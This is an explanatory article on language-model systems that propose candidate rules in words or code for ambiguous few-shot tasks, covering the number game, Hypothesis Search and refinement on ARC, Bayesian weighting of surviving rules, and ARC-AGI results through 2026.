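# Language models that propose hypotheses in words for ambiguous tasks and concepts

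## Why a few examples leave a task ambiguous

People often explain what they want with a few examples or a short instruction and leave the listener to infer the rest. This is inductive inference, which means going from particular cases to a general rule that also covers new ones. Since about 2023, researchers have built systems in which a large language model writes candidate rules in English or in code. Other parts of the system test the candidates on the examples, weigh them, and sometimes ask the person a question. Such a system can find the rule the person had in mind only if that rule is among the candidates.

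The number game is a standard small example. A hidden computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program accepts. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum gave the game to eight people, who rated 30 test numbers after each set of examples. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers about equally likely, with 8 slightly above 9, and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two nearly certain and all other numbers nearly impossible.

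Yet those four numbers fit many other rules. Here are three, counting the powers of two from 2 upwards:

| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Is 24 in? | Is 32 in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 2, 4, 6 and so on to 100 | yes | yes |
| Powers of two | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | no | yes |
| Powers of two except 32 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 | no | no |

Tenenbaum mentions a rule much like the last one, but with both 32 and 4 left out, as logically possible but psychologically implausible. Such a rule is implausible as a guess, but people do mean rules with exceptions, such as when a shop opens on weekdays except Wednesdays.

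If a learner is told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100, then 2^96 of the 2^100 possible sets, or about 8 × 10^28, fit the examples. Exactly half of those contain 32, and the same is true of every other number the learner has not seen. The examples alone therefore can't settle whether 32 belongs, and any opinion about it has to come from which sets the learner considers and which of those it prefers.

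Each rule in the table is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that determines how to treat every case, including unseen ones. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses a learner could consider. The candidate pool is the much smaller set of hypotheses that a model has actually proposed for one task. The intended concept, or intended rule, is the one that the person who set the task had in mind. A fitting hypothesis is one that agrees with every example so far, whether or not anyone intended it.

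Underdetermination means that several different hypotheses fit all the available examples. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term this way for scientific problems in *HypoSpace*, and argue that a learner should then cover the range of fitting hypotheses instead of stopping at one valid answer. Philosophers of science call underdetermination transient when more evidence could resolve it, as in the number game, where learning whether 32 fits would rule out at least one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* contrasts this with theories whose predictions never differ, such as Newton's mechanics with the universe at rest and with the universe moving at a constant speed.

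Transient ambiguity occurs in image classification. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a cat detector whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. Those pictures don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. Taylor et al. (2016) had posed the general problem of training a system to notice such cases and tell its users about them, under the name inductive ambiguity identification.

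### Realizability, and what happens without it

Realizability is the assumption that the intended concept is in the learner's hypothesis space. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines it formally. Let C be the class of concepts that might be the true one, and H the hypothesis space. Realizability holds if for every c in C there is some h in H that makes no errors on c, whatever distribution the cases come from. Because of the last condition, "powers of two" does not count as a match for "powers of two except 32". It makes no errors as long as 32 never comes up, but it fails under any distribution that includes 32.

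MIRI describes KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner keeps every model that has done well so far. If those models agree on a new case, the learner answers. If they disagree by more than a set margin, it flags the case as ambiguous and receives the true label. When the hypothesis space is small, finite and contains the truth, the learner can, with high probability, avoid serious errors without asking for too many labels.

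Suppose the intended rule is "powers of two except 32", but the learner considers only "even numbers" and "powers of two". These two rules disagree about 24, so the learner asks whether it fits, and the answer "no" eliminates "even numbers". With only one rule left, no disagreement prompts a question about 32, and the learner wrongly accepts it with full confidence. Eliminating a rule makes the remaining ones look better, even if the correct rule was never among them.

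MIRI names realizability as one of the main problems with KWIK learning because the real world is too large for a learner to represent in its hypotheses.

Learners that spread graded belief over their hypotheses, following Bayes' rule, also have trouble when the true hypothesis is not among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions belief then gathers around the available hypotheses nearest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had shown that there may be several such hypotheses and that belief need not settle on any of them. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* reports that when the candidates are almost equally wrong, the method tends to favor one strongly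 and reject the others, and uses this to explain why some evolutionary trees are inferred with unwarranted certainty. The theorems of Berk and of Kleijn and van der Vaart concern large samples, so they don't predict what happens with four examples, but they do show that more examples of the same kind won't fix the problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, points out that a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of its best hypothesis by no more than a fixed amount, even without realizability (when none of its hypotheses is true). But good calibration and good estimates of hidden quantities are no longer guaranteed. How much this matters depends on the use. If the intended rule is "powers of two except 32", the hypothesis "powers of two" is right about 99 numbers out of 100, but that average accuracy doesn't help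 a person who needs the right answer for 32.

A learner cannot always check whether the assumption holds. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) sketches a proof in which the learner's only hypothesis is that every label is a fair coin toss. An adversary either tosses a coin for each label or fixes a random yes or no for each input in advance. If there are so many possible inputs that none turns up twice, the learner cannot tell the two cases apart from any finite sample. The proof fails if the learner can draw several labels for the same input, because coin tosses would sometimes give different labels. A learner can also sometimes detect the problem in the number game with truthful answers. A "no" for 32 contradicts both "even numbers" and "powers of two", so the learner finds out that a hypothesis is missing, provided that 32 comes up.

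### From fixed lists to all sentences

Until recently, researchers usually wrote the hypothesis space by hand. Tenenbaum modelled the number game with 5,083 hypotheses: every interval of consecutive numbers, plus a few dozen arithmetical sets such as squares, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. Of these, 76 contain 16, 8, 2 and 64. They are the 74 intervals that begin at 1 or 2 and end at 64 or higher, the even numbers, and the powers of two. The space does not include "powers of two except 32", so the model could not infer that concept from any amount of evidence.

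Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a larger public set of human judgments, with 255 example sets drawn from 79 concepts. Some of those concepts combine operations, as in 2^n + 1, which gives 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65. The standard hypothesis space contains only simple rules, so its closest matches are "odd numbers" and some wide intervals.

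A fixed list of hypotheses can also be a poor match for what people find natural. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested a nearly identical space of 5,084 hypotheses on the same human data. For the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned about half its probability to "multiples of 6", a rule that people mostly missed or found unconvincing. Over all the test sets, its predictions correlated with human answers at 0.66. Fitting a separate starting weight for each hypothesis raised the correlation only to 0.67, while also letting the contents of each hypothesis change raised it to 0.78. A neural network that started from the Bayesian model and then trained on human answers reached 0.81. Missing rules probably don't explain all of this improvement, since the network also came to rely much more on "evens",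 "odds" and "ending in n", which were already on the list.

A more flexible approach replaces the list with a small programming language. The designer chooses some basic operations, and the hypothesis space becomes every program those operations can form. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, objects that each new kind of problem needs its own custom language, and that even then the search needs specialised machinery or a lot of computing. Ellis proposes using ordinary English instead. English sentences can express rules that no designer would have thought to include. For the single example 16, Ellis lists "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16" among the possibilities. In the number game, English can describe every possible set, because a sentence can list the set's members one by one.

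Tenenbaum's model weighed every hypothesis it had, but a learner that uses English has to work with a sample because there are too many possible sentences to go through. Ellis drew up to about 100 candidates per problem and found that 50 to 100 were enough for a decent match with human judgments. However, a sample that matches people's average judgments may still not contain the rule that one particular person meant.

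### Learning as a search for a description

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) introduced the idea of learning a task by looking for the right sentence. They started from the observation that language already marks out the distinctions people care about. For example, "left of the circle" is easier to say than "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column". They also wanted to avoid hand-built programming languages, which work for editing text but are hard or impossible to design for images.

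Their method has two parts. An interpretation model f takes an input x and a description w and produces an output, for instance the probability that a picture matches a caption. Learning a new task then means finding the description with the lowest total error on the examples (x_j, y_j):

w* = argmin over all strings w of Σ_j L( f(x_j; w), y_j )

Here L measures the error on one example. Since there are infinitely many strings, a proposal model uses the examples to generate a fixed number of likely descriptions, 10 or 100 in these experiments, and the system keeps the best. On a task in which four pictures illustrate a concept and the learner must decide whether a fifth fits, the method was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the best competing method that did not search over descriptions. When the researchers supplied the true description, the score rose to 78%. A better search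 could therefore have added about eight percentage points, and the remaining errors came from applying the description to the pictures.

The winning descriptions rarely matched the true ones, even when the answers were correct. The reason is easy to see in the number game, where "even numbers", "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" all have zero error on 16, 8, 2 and 64. They tie for the minimum, and the formula has no way to break the tie.

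Later systems keep this outline and add steps to deal with the tie. A language model reads the examples and proposes several candidate rules. The system translates each rule into runnable code, typically a short Python function, and tests it on the examples, which eliminates "multiples of four" because the examples include 2. It weights the remaining rules by how plausible they were beforehand and how probable they make the examples. If those rules still disagree, the system can ask "Does 32 belong?" to separate the two power rules. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), Wang, Zelikman and colleagues built a system that proposes, translates and tests rules, and Ellis added the weighting. A person would also ask when the rule is unclear. LessWrong's entry on *inductive ambiguity* imagines photographs that could be sorted by whether they show tanks, by weather or by brightness, and a human who describes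 the difference in words and asks which was meant.

### Three ways to lose the intended rule

A system can miss the intended rule in three ways: its language can't express the rule, the proposer never writes it down, or a later step wrongly discards it.

Concepts in the number game are unusually easy to put into words. Ellis restricts the method to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and sets aside "dog" and "chewing", which depend on perception and movement. A person can recognise a dog at once without being able to write a rule that separates dogs from everything else.

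Failure to propose has a close parallel in the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another theory, not yet conceived, just as well. On this account, the evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later theories that replaced it. Philip Kitcher answers worries of this kind by arguing that the mere possibility of a rival should not shake anyone's confidence, and that the doubter should first produce one. That demand is reasonable in physics, where serious rivals are hard to construct, but it has less force for tasks set by example, because rivals are easy to construct, as the table above shows, and the person who set the task knows which one is right.

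Two studies measured how often language models fail to propose the correct rule. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, write 64 hypotheses for each of 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. Human annotators found a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the puzzles. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, ran a similar system on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers, and the correct rule was among the 64 proposals in 46.4% of trials. That average includes early trials with few or no examples, where even a perfect reasoner would often have lacked enough information to find the rule, so the failure rate overstates how many failures were due to the model.

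Correct hypotheses are also lost when a system wrongly discards them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write code for the 49 puzzles that had a correct hypothesis, and only 33 ended in a correct program. To save effort, the system of Parab and colleagues had a model condense the 64 proposals into 8 before testing any of them, which lost 26% of the correct ones. In three quarters of the trials where that happened, the system still produced a program that gave the right output for a new list, because the model that writes the code also sees the examples and can find a working program without the correct hypothesis. But one correct output is weak evidence that the program follows the right rule. If the rule were "powers of two except 32", a program for "powers of two" would pass the same kind of check on every number except 32.

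## Proposing rules in words, writing them as code and testing them on examples

Much of the evidence on systems that propose rules in words comes from ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns every input into its output. The solver must produce the output for a new input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an output can differ in size from its input. In one task, the input is a black 8 by 8 grid containing one small coloured shape, and the output is that shape cut out and repeated side by side.

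The original corpus has 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Hypothesis Search on only 100 randomly chosen training tasks because GPT-4 was expensive to run.

### The steps of Hypothesis Search

The system works through each task as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the puzzle format, two sample problems with rules that people wrote, and the grids of the current task as arrays of numbers with a key to the colours. It writes 64 candidate rules in English. The researchers set the sampling so that the answers vary.
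2. GPT-4 reads all 64 rules and condenses them into 8.
3. For each of the 8 rules, GPT-4 writes 8 Python functions that take an input grid and return an output grid. The prompt contains both the rule and the examples.
4. The system runs each function on the example inputs and compares the results with the true outputs. If a function reproduces every example, the system uses it to answer the test input.
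5. If no function for a rule passes, the system looks for the first example that each function gets wrong. It sends GPT-4 the error message, or the expected and actual outputs, and GPT-4 writes a revised function. This repair step runs up to three times.

If every function still fails somewhere, the system falls back on the one that reproduces the most examples. With P as the set of functions and (x_i, y_i) as the examples, it chooses

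p* = argmax over p in P of the number of examples i for which p(x_i) = y_i

As in the number game, testing on the examples doesn't rank the hypotheses that fit them all.

The condensing step is there to save money. Testing one rule, with 8 functions and two rounds of repair, cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per task. As an alternative, the researchers had a person read the 64 rules and pick a correct one if there was one.

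### Why the system uses both words and code

An English rule can name the important features of a task and leave out the details. For example, "Cut out the shape and repeat it" leaves out how to find the shape. But a computer can't run the sentence to check it, and two readers may understand it differently. A Python function gives a definite output for each input, so the system can check it on the examples and reuse it on new grids. Writing one takes many small decisions about rows, columns and boundaries, which can make it harder for a model to find the pattern. For the task with the coloured shape, GPT-4's function finds all the cells that aren't black, takes the smallest rectangle that contains them, and joins two copies of it.

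Wang and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without each part:

| What GPT-4 did | ARC tasks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gave the output grid directly | 17 |
| Wrote 64 programs, with no English rules | 23 |
| Wrote programs from 8 summarised rules | 30 |
| Wrote programs from a correct rule that a person picked from the 64 | 33 |
| Wrote programs from a rule that a person had written | 45 |

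The human-written rules came from LARC, a collection of people's descriptions of ARC tasks.

GPT-4 solved 45 tasks when it wrote programs from human-written rules, but only 19 when it applied the same rules itself, without writing a program. It also solved 19 when it applied its own rules this way.

The benefit of English is less certain on ARC. The system with summarised rules solved 30 tasks after three rounds of repair, while the version that wrote programs directly solved 23, and the researchers describe no repair for it. Before any repair, the system with summarised rules solved 24, so much of its apparent gain may come from repair.

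English rules helped more on two simpler sets of problems. On List Functions, where a rule turns one list of numbers into another, 64 programs written directly solved 59 of 100 tasks, while one program for each of 64 English rules solved 69. On 1D-ARC, which reduces the grids to a single row, English rules raised the score from 61.1% to 73.1%. They made no difference on 89 text-editing problems of the kind that spreadsheet software solves, where GPT-4 scored 94.3% with or without them.

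### Where the correct rules were lost

GPT-4 proposed a correct rule for only 49 of the 100 ARC tasks. It could recognise points, lines, rectangles, repetition and symmetry, but had trouble with more complex shapes, very large grids, and relations such as one object moving, growing or lying inside another. The format was probably part of the problem, since GPT-4 read the pictures as rows of numbers. On 1D-ARC, where text loses less of the layout, 16 proposals were enough to produce reasonably correct rules.

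Another 16 tasks had a correct rule but failed at the coding step, even after repair. Some rules are hard for anyone to program. For example, one task requires finding an irregular shape and filling it with an irregular pattern, which is easier to see than to specify.

Other failures came from wording. A person described one task as copying the "color pattern on the left side" of the grid, and GPT-4 wrote a program that treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4's own rule for the same task mentioned a 3 by 3 coloured square and led to a correct program. So a description that is clear to a person can be a poor instruction for the model that writes the code.

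Even with a human-written rule for every task, GPT-4 solved only 45 tasks, 12 more than with the best of its own rules, so better proposals would have helped only a limited amount. The researchers also tried Parsel, a method that splits a program into parts, writes several versions of each part and searches through the combinations. It raised the score with human-written rules to 47.5% but lowered the score with GPT-4's rules. An older program solved 43% of the same tasks by searching for programs in a hand-designed language, without a language model.

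Summarising also slightly reduced the number of tasks solved. Of the 49 tasks with a correct rule among the 64, the system solved 28 after summarising and 33 when a person chose the rule. The summaries were often vague. For the task with the coloured shape, the summary was to expand or duplicate the shape "according to the specified pattern", without specifying a pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it, presumably because the prompt also included the examples. The examples may also explain how the system solved two further tasks for which none of the original 64 rules was correct.

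Repair recovered some of the losses. Three rounds of it raised the score from 24 to 30 with summarised rules, from 26 to 33 with human-selected rules, and from 38 to 45 with human-written ones. Most of the gain came in the first round. Repair can correct a program that crashes or mishandles an edge, but it doesn't generate new English rules, so it can't help when none of the candidate rules contains the right idea.

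### How much a passed test proves

Wang and colleagues found only one ARC task in which a program reproduced all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test input. They therefore treat the score of 33 with human-selected rules as an approximate lower bound on what the system would achieve if it tested all 64 rules.

ARC examples are an unusually demanding test of a rule. A 3 by 3 output in ten colours can take a billion forms, so a wrong rule will rarely reproduce several outputs by luck. Passing the examples is much weaker evidence in the number game, where each example is only a number that the rule must accept. A rule that accepts half the numbers, such as "even numbers", has about a one in sixteen chance of accepting four numbers picked at random.

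Even on ARC, one correct test output doesn't prove that a program follows the intended rule. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of tasks may need extra steps to catch programs that fit the examples but generalise wrongly.

### Revising the best rule against its failures

Hypothesis Search repairs programs but leaves the English rules as they are. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, studied a method that revises the rule itself. In each round, the model proposes N rules, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, applies each rule to the examples. The score of a rule h is the share of the k examples that it gets right:

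s(h) = (1/k) × the number of examples i for which I(h)(x_i) = y_i

Here I(h) is the function that the interpreter builds from the rule h. The system keeps the rule with the highest score and shows the model the examples that this rule got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs. The model then proposes new rules. The process stops when a rule gets every example right or after T rounds. The researchers used at most five rules per round and at most three rounds.

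A language model first translates each plain-English rule into a Python function. Unlike in Hypothesis Search, the translator doesn't see the examples, so it can't use them to fix a vague or incorrect rule. The score therefore better measures whether the proposing model put a working rule into words.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on four sets of tasks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects switch on a machine. In MiniSCAN, it infers a small grammar that translates made-up words into sequences of colours. The other two were List Functions and MiniARC, which has 5 by 5 grids. The table shows the share of tasks in which GPT-4 got every unseen case right:

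| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 28.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| One rule, one round | 45.0% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
| Five rules, one round | 48.0% | 70.0% | 52.4% | 9.2% |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 47.0% | 95.0% | 52.8% | 6.9% |
| Five rules, up to three rounds | 59.0% | 85.0% | 61.2% | 14.6% |

Proposing more rules per round and running more rounds both helped in most cases. On MiniSCAN, however, proposing five rules per round did worse than proposing one when there were three rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing from more rules based on how well they fit the examples may favour rules that fit those examples too closely and generalise less well.

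MiniARC remained hard. Refinement barely beat direct answers on complete tasks and got fewer individual cases right (18.7% against 33.1%). A direct answer can be right for one grid even if the model has no rule for the whole task, but a wrong rule tends to produce several wrong answers.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write its rules directly in Python. Python rules scored 65.6% on List Functions and 13.8% on MiniARC, compared with 61.2% and 14.6% for English rules. English had an advantage on List Functions in the study by Wang and colleagues, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the system.

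GPT-4 usually revised a rule by making small changes. For one list task, it first proposed removing the number 2. After seeing where this failed, it proposed removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Adding an exception is appropriate when the intended rule has one, as with "powers of two except 32". But if the first idea is entirely wrong, adding exceptions can make the rule fit more examples without bringing it closer to the intended one.

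Incorrect examples are another problem because they make the correct rule fail the test. In each List Functions task, the researchers changed one or two numbers in the output of one of the eight examples. With five rules and three rounds, GPT-3.5's score fell from 35.6% to 15.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 2's fell from 36.0% to 13.2%. People also wrote worse rules when an example was wrong, but the decline was generally smaller than GPT-4's.

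### Proposing a rule and applying it

The models of 2023 were better at proposing rules than at following them. Qiu and colleagues took the rules that GPT-4 had produced through refinement and asked GPT-4 to apply them to new cases, in place of the interpreter:

| Who applied GPT-4's rules | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 59.0% | 85.0% | 61.2% | 14.6% |
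| GPT-4 | 47.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.4% |

The figures again count only tasks in which every unseen case was right. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got 67.6% of individual cases right but never got a whole task right. Applying that grammar takes many steps, and one mistake makes an answer wrong. GPT-4 still did worse than the interpreter when asked to reason step by step, and its score on ACRE fell to 25.0%. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2 also did worse than the interpreter wherever their rules had worked at all.

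A model that misapplies rules can also make mistakes when testing them against the examples, rejecting a correct rule or keeping a wrong one. In a version of refinement where GPT-4 checked its own proposals without an interpreter, it completed 32.0% of ACRE tasks and no MiniSCAN tasks.

The gap was smaller when the rule was simple to apply. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave models five examples of a linear function such as y = 5x + 3 and asked for the output for a new number. GPT-4 Turbo was right 30% of the time from the examples alone and 96% when it also had the correct formula. Models also did markedly better than with examples alone when they proposed five formulas and chose one.

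The same study tested translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Having models work out vocabulary and grammar rules first didn't improve most translations. A real dictionary and grammar sketch didn't help most models much either, so the difficulty was in using the rules as well as finding them. Liu and colleagues also found that a model's skill at proposing rules was generally unrelated to how well it learned directly from examples, so a model may answer new cases correctly but be unable to state a rule that a person could check.

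### ARC scores in late 2026

The ARC results above describe models from 2023, and scores have since risen a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly competition, now calls the original corpus ARC-AGI-1 and has added a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original test. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

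In 2025, the winning competition entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the results of December 4, 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%.

Methods that search over explicit rules contributed to this progress. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a 2024 system by Ryan Greenblatt in which a language model wrote and revised thousands of programs per task. Later that year, Jeremy Berman improved on it by repeatedly selecting and varying the best programs. For ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched from evolving Python code to English instructions, and narrowly beat a system by Eric Pang that built a library of Python programs.

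*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest recent systems, which also writes and tests programs. Several agents, each a language model that can run code, work on a puzzle separately. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids.

| Date | System | What it searches over | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
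| June 2024 | Greenblatt | Programs | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0% |
| December 2024 | Berman | Python programs | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% |
| September 2025 | Pang | Python programs | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% |
| September 2025 | Berman | English instructions | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% |
| December 2026 | Frieder | Programs | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.22% |

The first four scores come from semi-private tasks and the last from the competition's public leaderboard, so small differences between them mean little. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from searching over rules, since the underlying models became far stronger too. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. Another system, by the company Noemon, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose, check and refine a set of instructions. It reached 92.5% in April 2026, but on the public training tasks of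 ARC-AGI-2.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed examples with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, so a system can choose its own tests. Frieder's agents test a possible rule with a short series of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. A system called Retrodict reached 99.9% on the public demonstration games. According to ARC Prize, Retrodict requires each proposed rule to account for the recorded history of the game before the agent makes another move.

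General-purpose models can also do well on these games, depending on how much of their earlier work they keep. EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another. The first setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second also preserves the model's reasoning state, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

These scores make the 2023 figure of 49 tasks out of 100 a poor guide to what current models can propose. But the scores don't show that current systems would usually find what a person meant by a few casual examples. People with no training can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the examples are enough for people to agree on an answer. Everyday examples are often less complete, like the four numbers in the number game.

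### Proposing and checking several rules without code

*HERO'S JOURNEY*, a benchmark that Zheng, Misra and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tests whether models can find a rule and then act on it. The model plays a text adventure in which it has to defeat a guardian. It has to work out from accounts of earlier adventures how a guardian's class and role determine what the hero needs. In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which item to buy, and in the other four it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

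The rules take four forms. The two traits can add up, control separate properties, or interact so that the class decides what the role controls. In the fourth, one role overrides the usual rule, much as 32 is an exception in "powers of two except 32". The researchers chose accounts with enough information to determine the rule, at least among the kinds the benchmark considers, so a failure is not due to missing information.

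The main score combines success with efficiency, because a model could also win by trying every option. If trying everything takes n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five possible items, success on the first attempt counts as 1, on the second as 0.375, and on the fifth as 0. The final score is the average efficiency of the games won multiplied by the share of games won.

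Seven people averaged 0.64 over the eight tasks. The best of six models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.51. It did better than people on some of the item tasks but scored 0.03 on one of the tasks with extra steps, where people scored 0.57. The six did not include the strongest models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Zheng and colleagues then gave two of the models a prompt based on the refinement method of Qiu and colleagues. It told the model to propose several distinct rules, check each against every account, and select the one with the most support before acting. The model did all of this in its own text, with no interpreter to run the rules. The table averages the scores over the four tasks of each type:

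| Model and type of task | Ordinary prompt | Propose, check and select |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, items | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, extra steps | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, items | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, extra steps | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The prompt helped Qwen, the weaker model on the item tasks, a good deal, but it made no reliable difference to either model on the tasks with extra steps. One reason may be that the models had to carry out the steps as well as find the rule. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the extra step, its accuracy was 0.27 higher than its score when it played the game. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so difficulty in carrying out the steps can't explain both models' results.

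Another prompt, IDEA, asked the model to form a rule, try it in the game and revise it after a failed attempt. Across both models and all eight tasks, IDEA raised the average score by 0.097, compared with 0.059 for proposing and checking several rules in text. The study did not establish why, but one possible reason is that a failed attempt gives the model evidence that doesn't depend on its ability to apply its own rule correctly.

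## Weighing the rules that survive

Testing can't distinguish between rules that fit all the examples, such as "even numbers" and the two power rules after 16, 8, 2 and 64. Ellis's 2023 system ranks such rules using Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a rule was before the examples with how probable the examples would be if the rule were true.

### Bayes' rule over English sentences

Ellis treats each rule C as an English sentence. For K examples, X_1 to X_K, the formula is

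p(C | X_1, ..., X_K) ∝ p(C) × p(X_1 | C) × ... × p(X_K | C)

On the right side, p(C) is the prior and the product of the other factors is the likelihood. The left side is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system computes the right side for every rule and divides each result by the total, so the posteriors sum to one.

The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. Ellis assumes that each example is a random draw from the numbers the rule accepts, apart from occasional errors:

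p(X | C) = (1 − ε) × [X is in C] / |C| + ε / 100

Here |C| is how many numbers the rule accepts, and the square bracket equals 1 if X is one of them and 0 if not. The small number ε is the chance that an example is picked at random from 1 to 100, regardless of the rule. To find |C|, the system has a language model translate the rule into Python, then runs the code on all hundred numbers.

If ε is zero, a rule that excludes any example gets a likelihood of zero. A positive ε keeps the likelihood above zero. With ε at 0.05, a 63 typed by mistake among the powers of two multiplies the likelihood of "powers of two" by 0.0005, a heavy penalty that later examples can still make up for.

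Dividing by |C| separates rules that all fit the examples. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. Among the rules that accept every example, those that accept fewer numbers get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. For instance, only 6 of the 50 even numbers up to 100 are powers of two. Four random examples would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries if the rule were "even numbers", but every time if it were "powers of two".

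The next table applies the formula to 16, 8, 2 and 64 with no errors (ε = 0). The priors are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the third rule was never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.50 | (1/50)^4 = 0.00000016 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Powers of two | 0.49 | (1/6)^4 = 0.00077 | 95.92% | 99.98% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 0.01 | (1/5)^4 = 0.0016 | 4.06% | 0% |

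"Powers of two except 32" has the highest likelihood of the three rules, but it ranks second solely because its prior is low. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook chapter based on Tenenbaum's work, explains that this rule accounts for the absence of 32 from the examples, which would otherwise be a small coincidence.

To predict whether a new number belongs, the system adds up the posteriors of all the rules that accept it:

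p(y is in C | X_1, ..., X_K) = Σ over C of p(C | X_1, ..., X_K) × [y is in C]

With all three rules in the pool, 32 gets a probability of about 96%. Without the third rule, it gets 100%. The weights in the last column still sum to one because the system divides by the total weight of the rules it has, so they don't show that a rule is missing.

Murphy points out that there is no sharp distinction between leaving a hypothesis out and giving it a prior of zero. A child and a mathematics professor could share one hypothesis space, with the child's prior set to zero for the advanced concepts. When a language model supplies the candidates, any rule it doesn't write effectively has a prior of zero, even if the formula would have given it a high one.

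More examples would help the third rule only slowly. Each random example other than 32 multiplies that rule's odds against "powers of two" by 6/5. Starting from priors of 0.01 and 0.49, the rule with the exception would need 22 such examples to become more probable than "powers of two". Few people would give that many examples to explain a task.

### When examples are not random draws

The size principle holds under what Murphy calls strong sampling, where someone draws the examples from the concept. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the rule, then labels each as in or out of the concept. Four powers of two in a row would still be surprising, but the surprise would be about how the numbers were picked. Every rule that agrees with the labels would have the same likelihood, so the posteriors in the table would equal the priors, and the number 24 would get a probability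 of 50% instead of 0.02%.

Tenenbaum tested what each part of the calculation contributes. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings (R² = 0.91). Replacing the size principle with a pass-or-fail likelihood lowered this to 74%. That version did well after a single example but didn't sharpen its predictions after four. Keeping the size principle but predicting only from the rule with the highest likelihood gave 47%, largely because this version picks one very narrow rule even after a single example.

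People don't always apply the size principle. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested it on judgments about which things share a property. People followed it more often when the instructions made clear that the examples were drawn from the concept than when the examples were chosen without regard to the concept or the sampling was unspecified. Even when the instructions were clear, people didn't follow it consistently.

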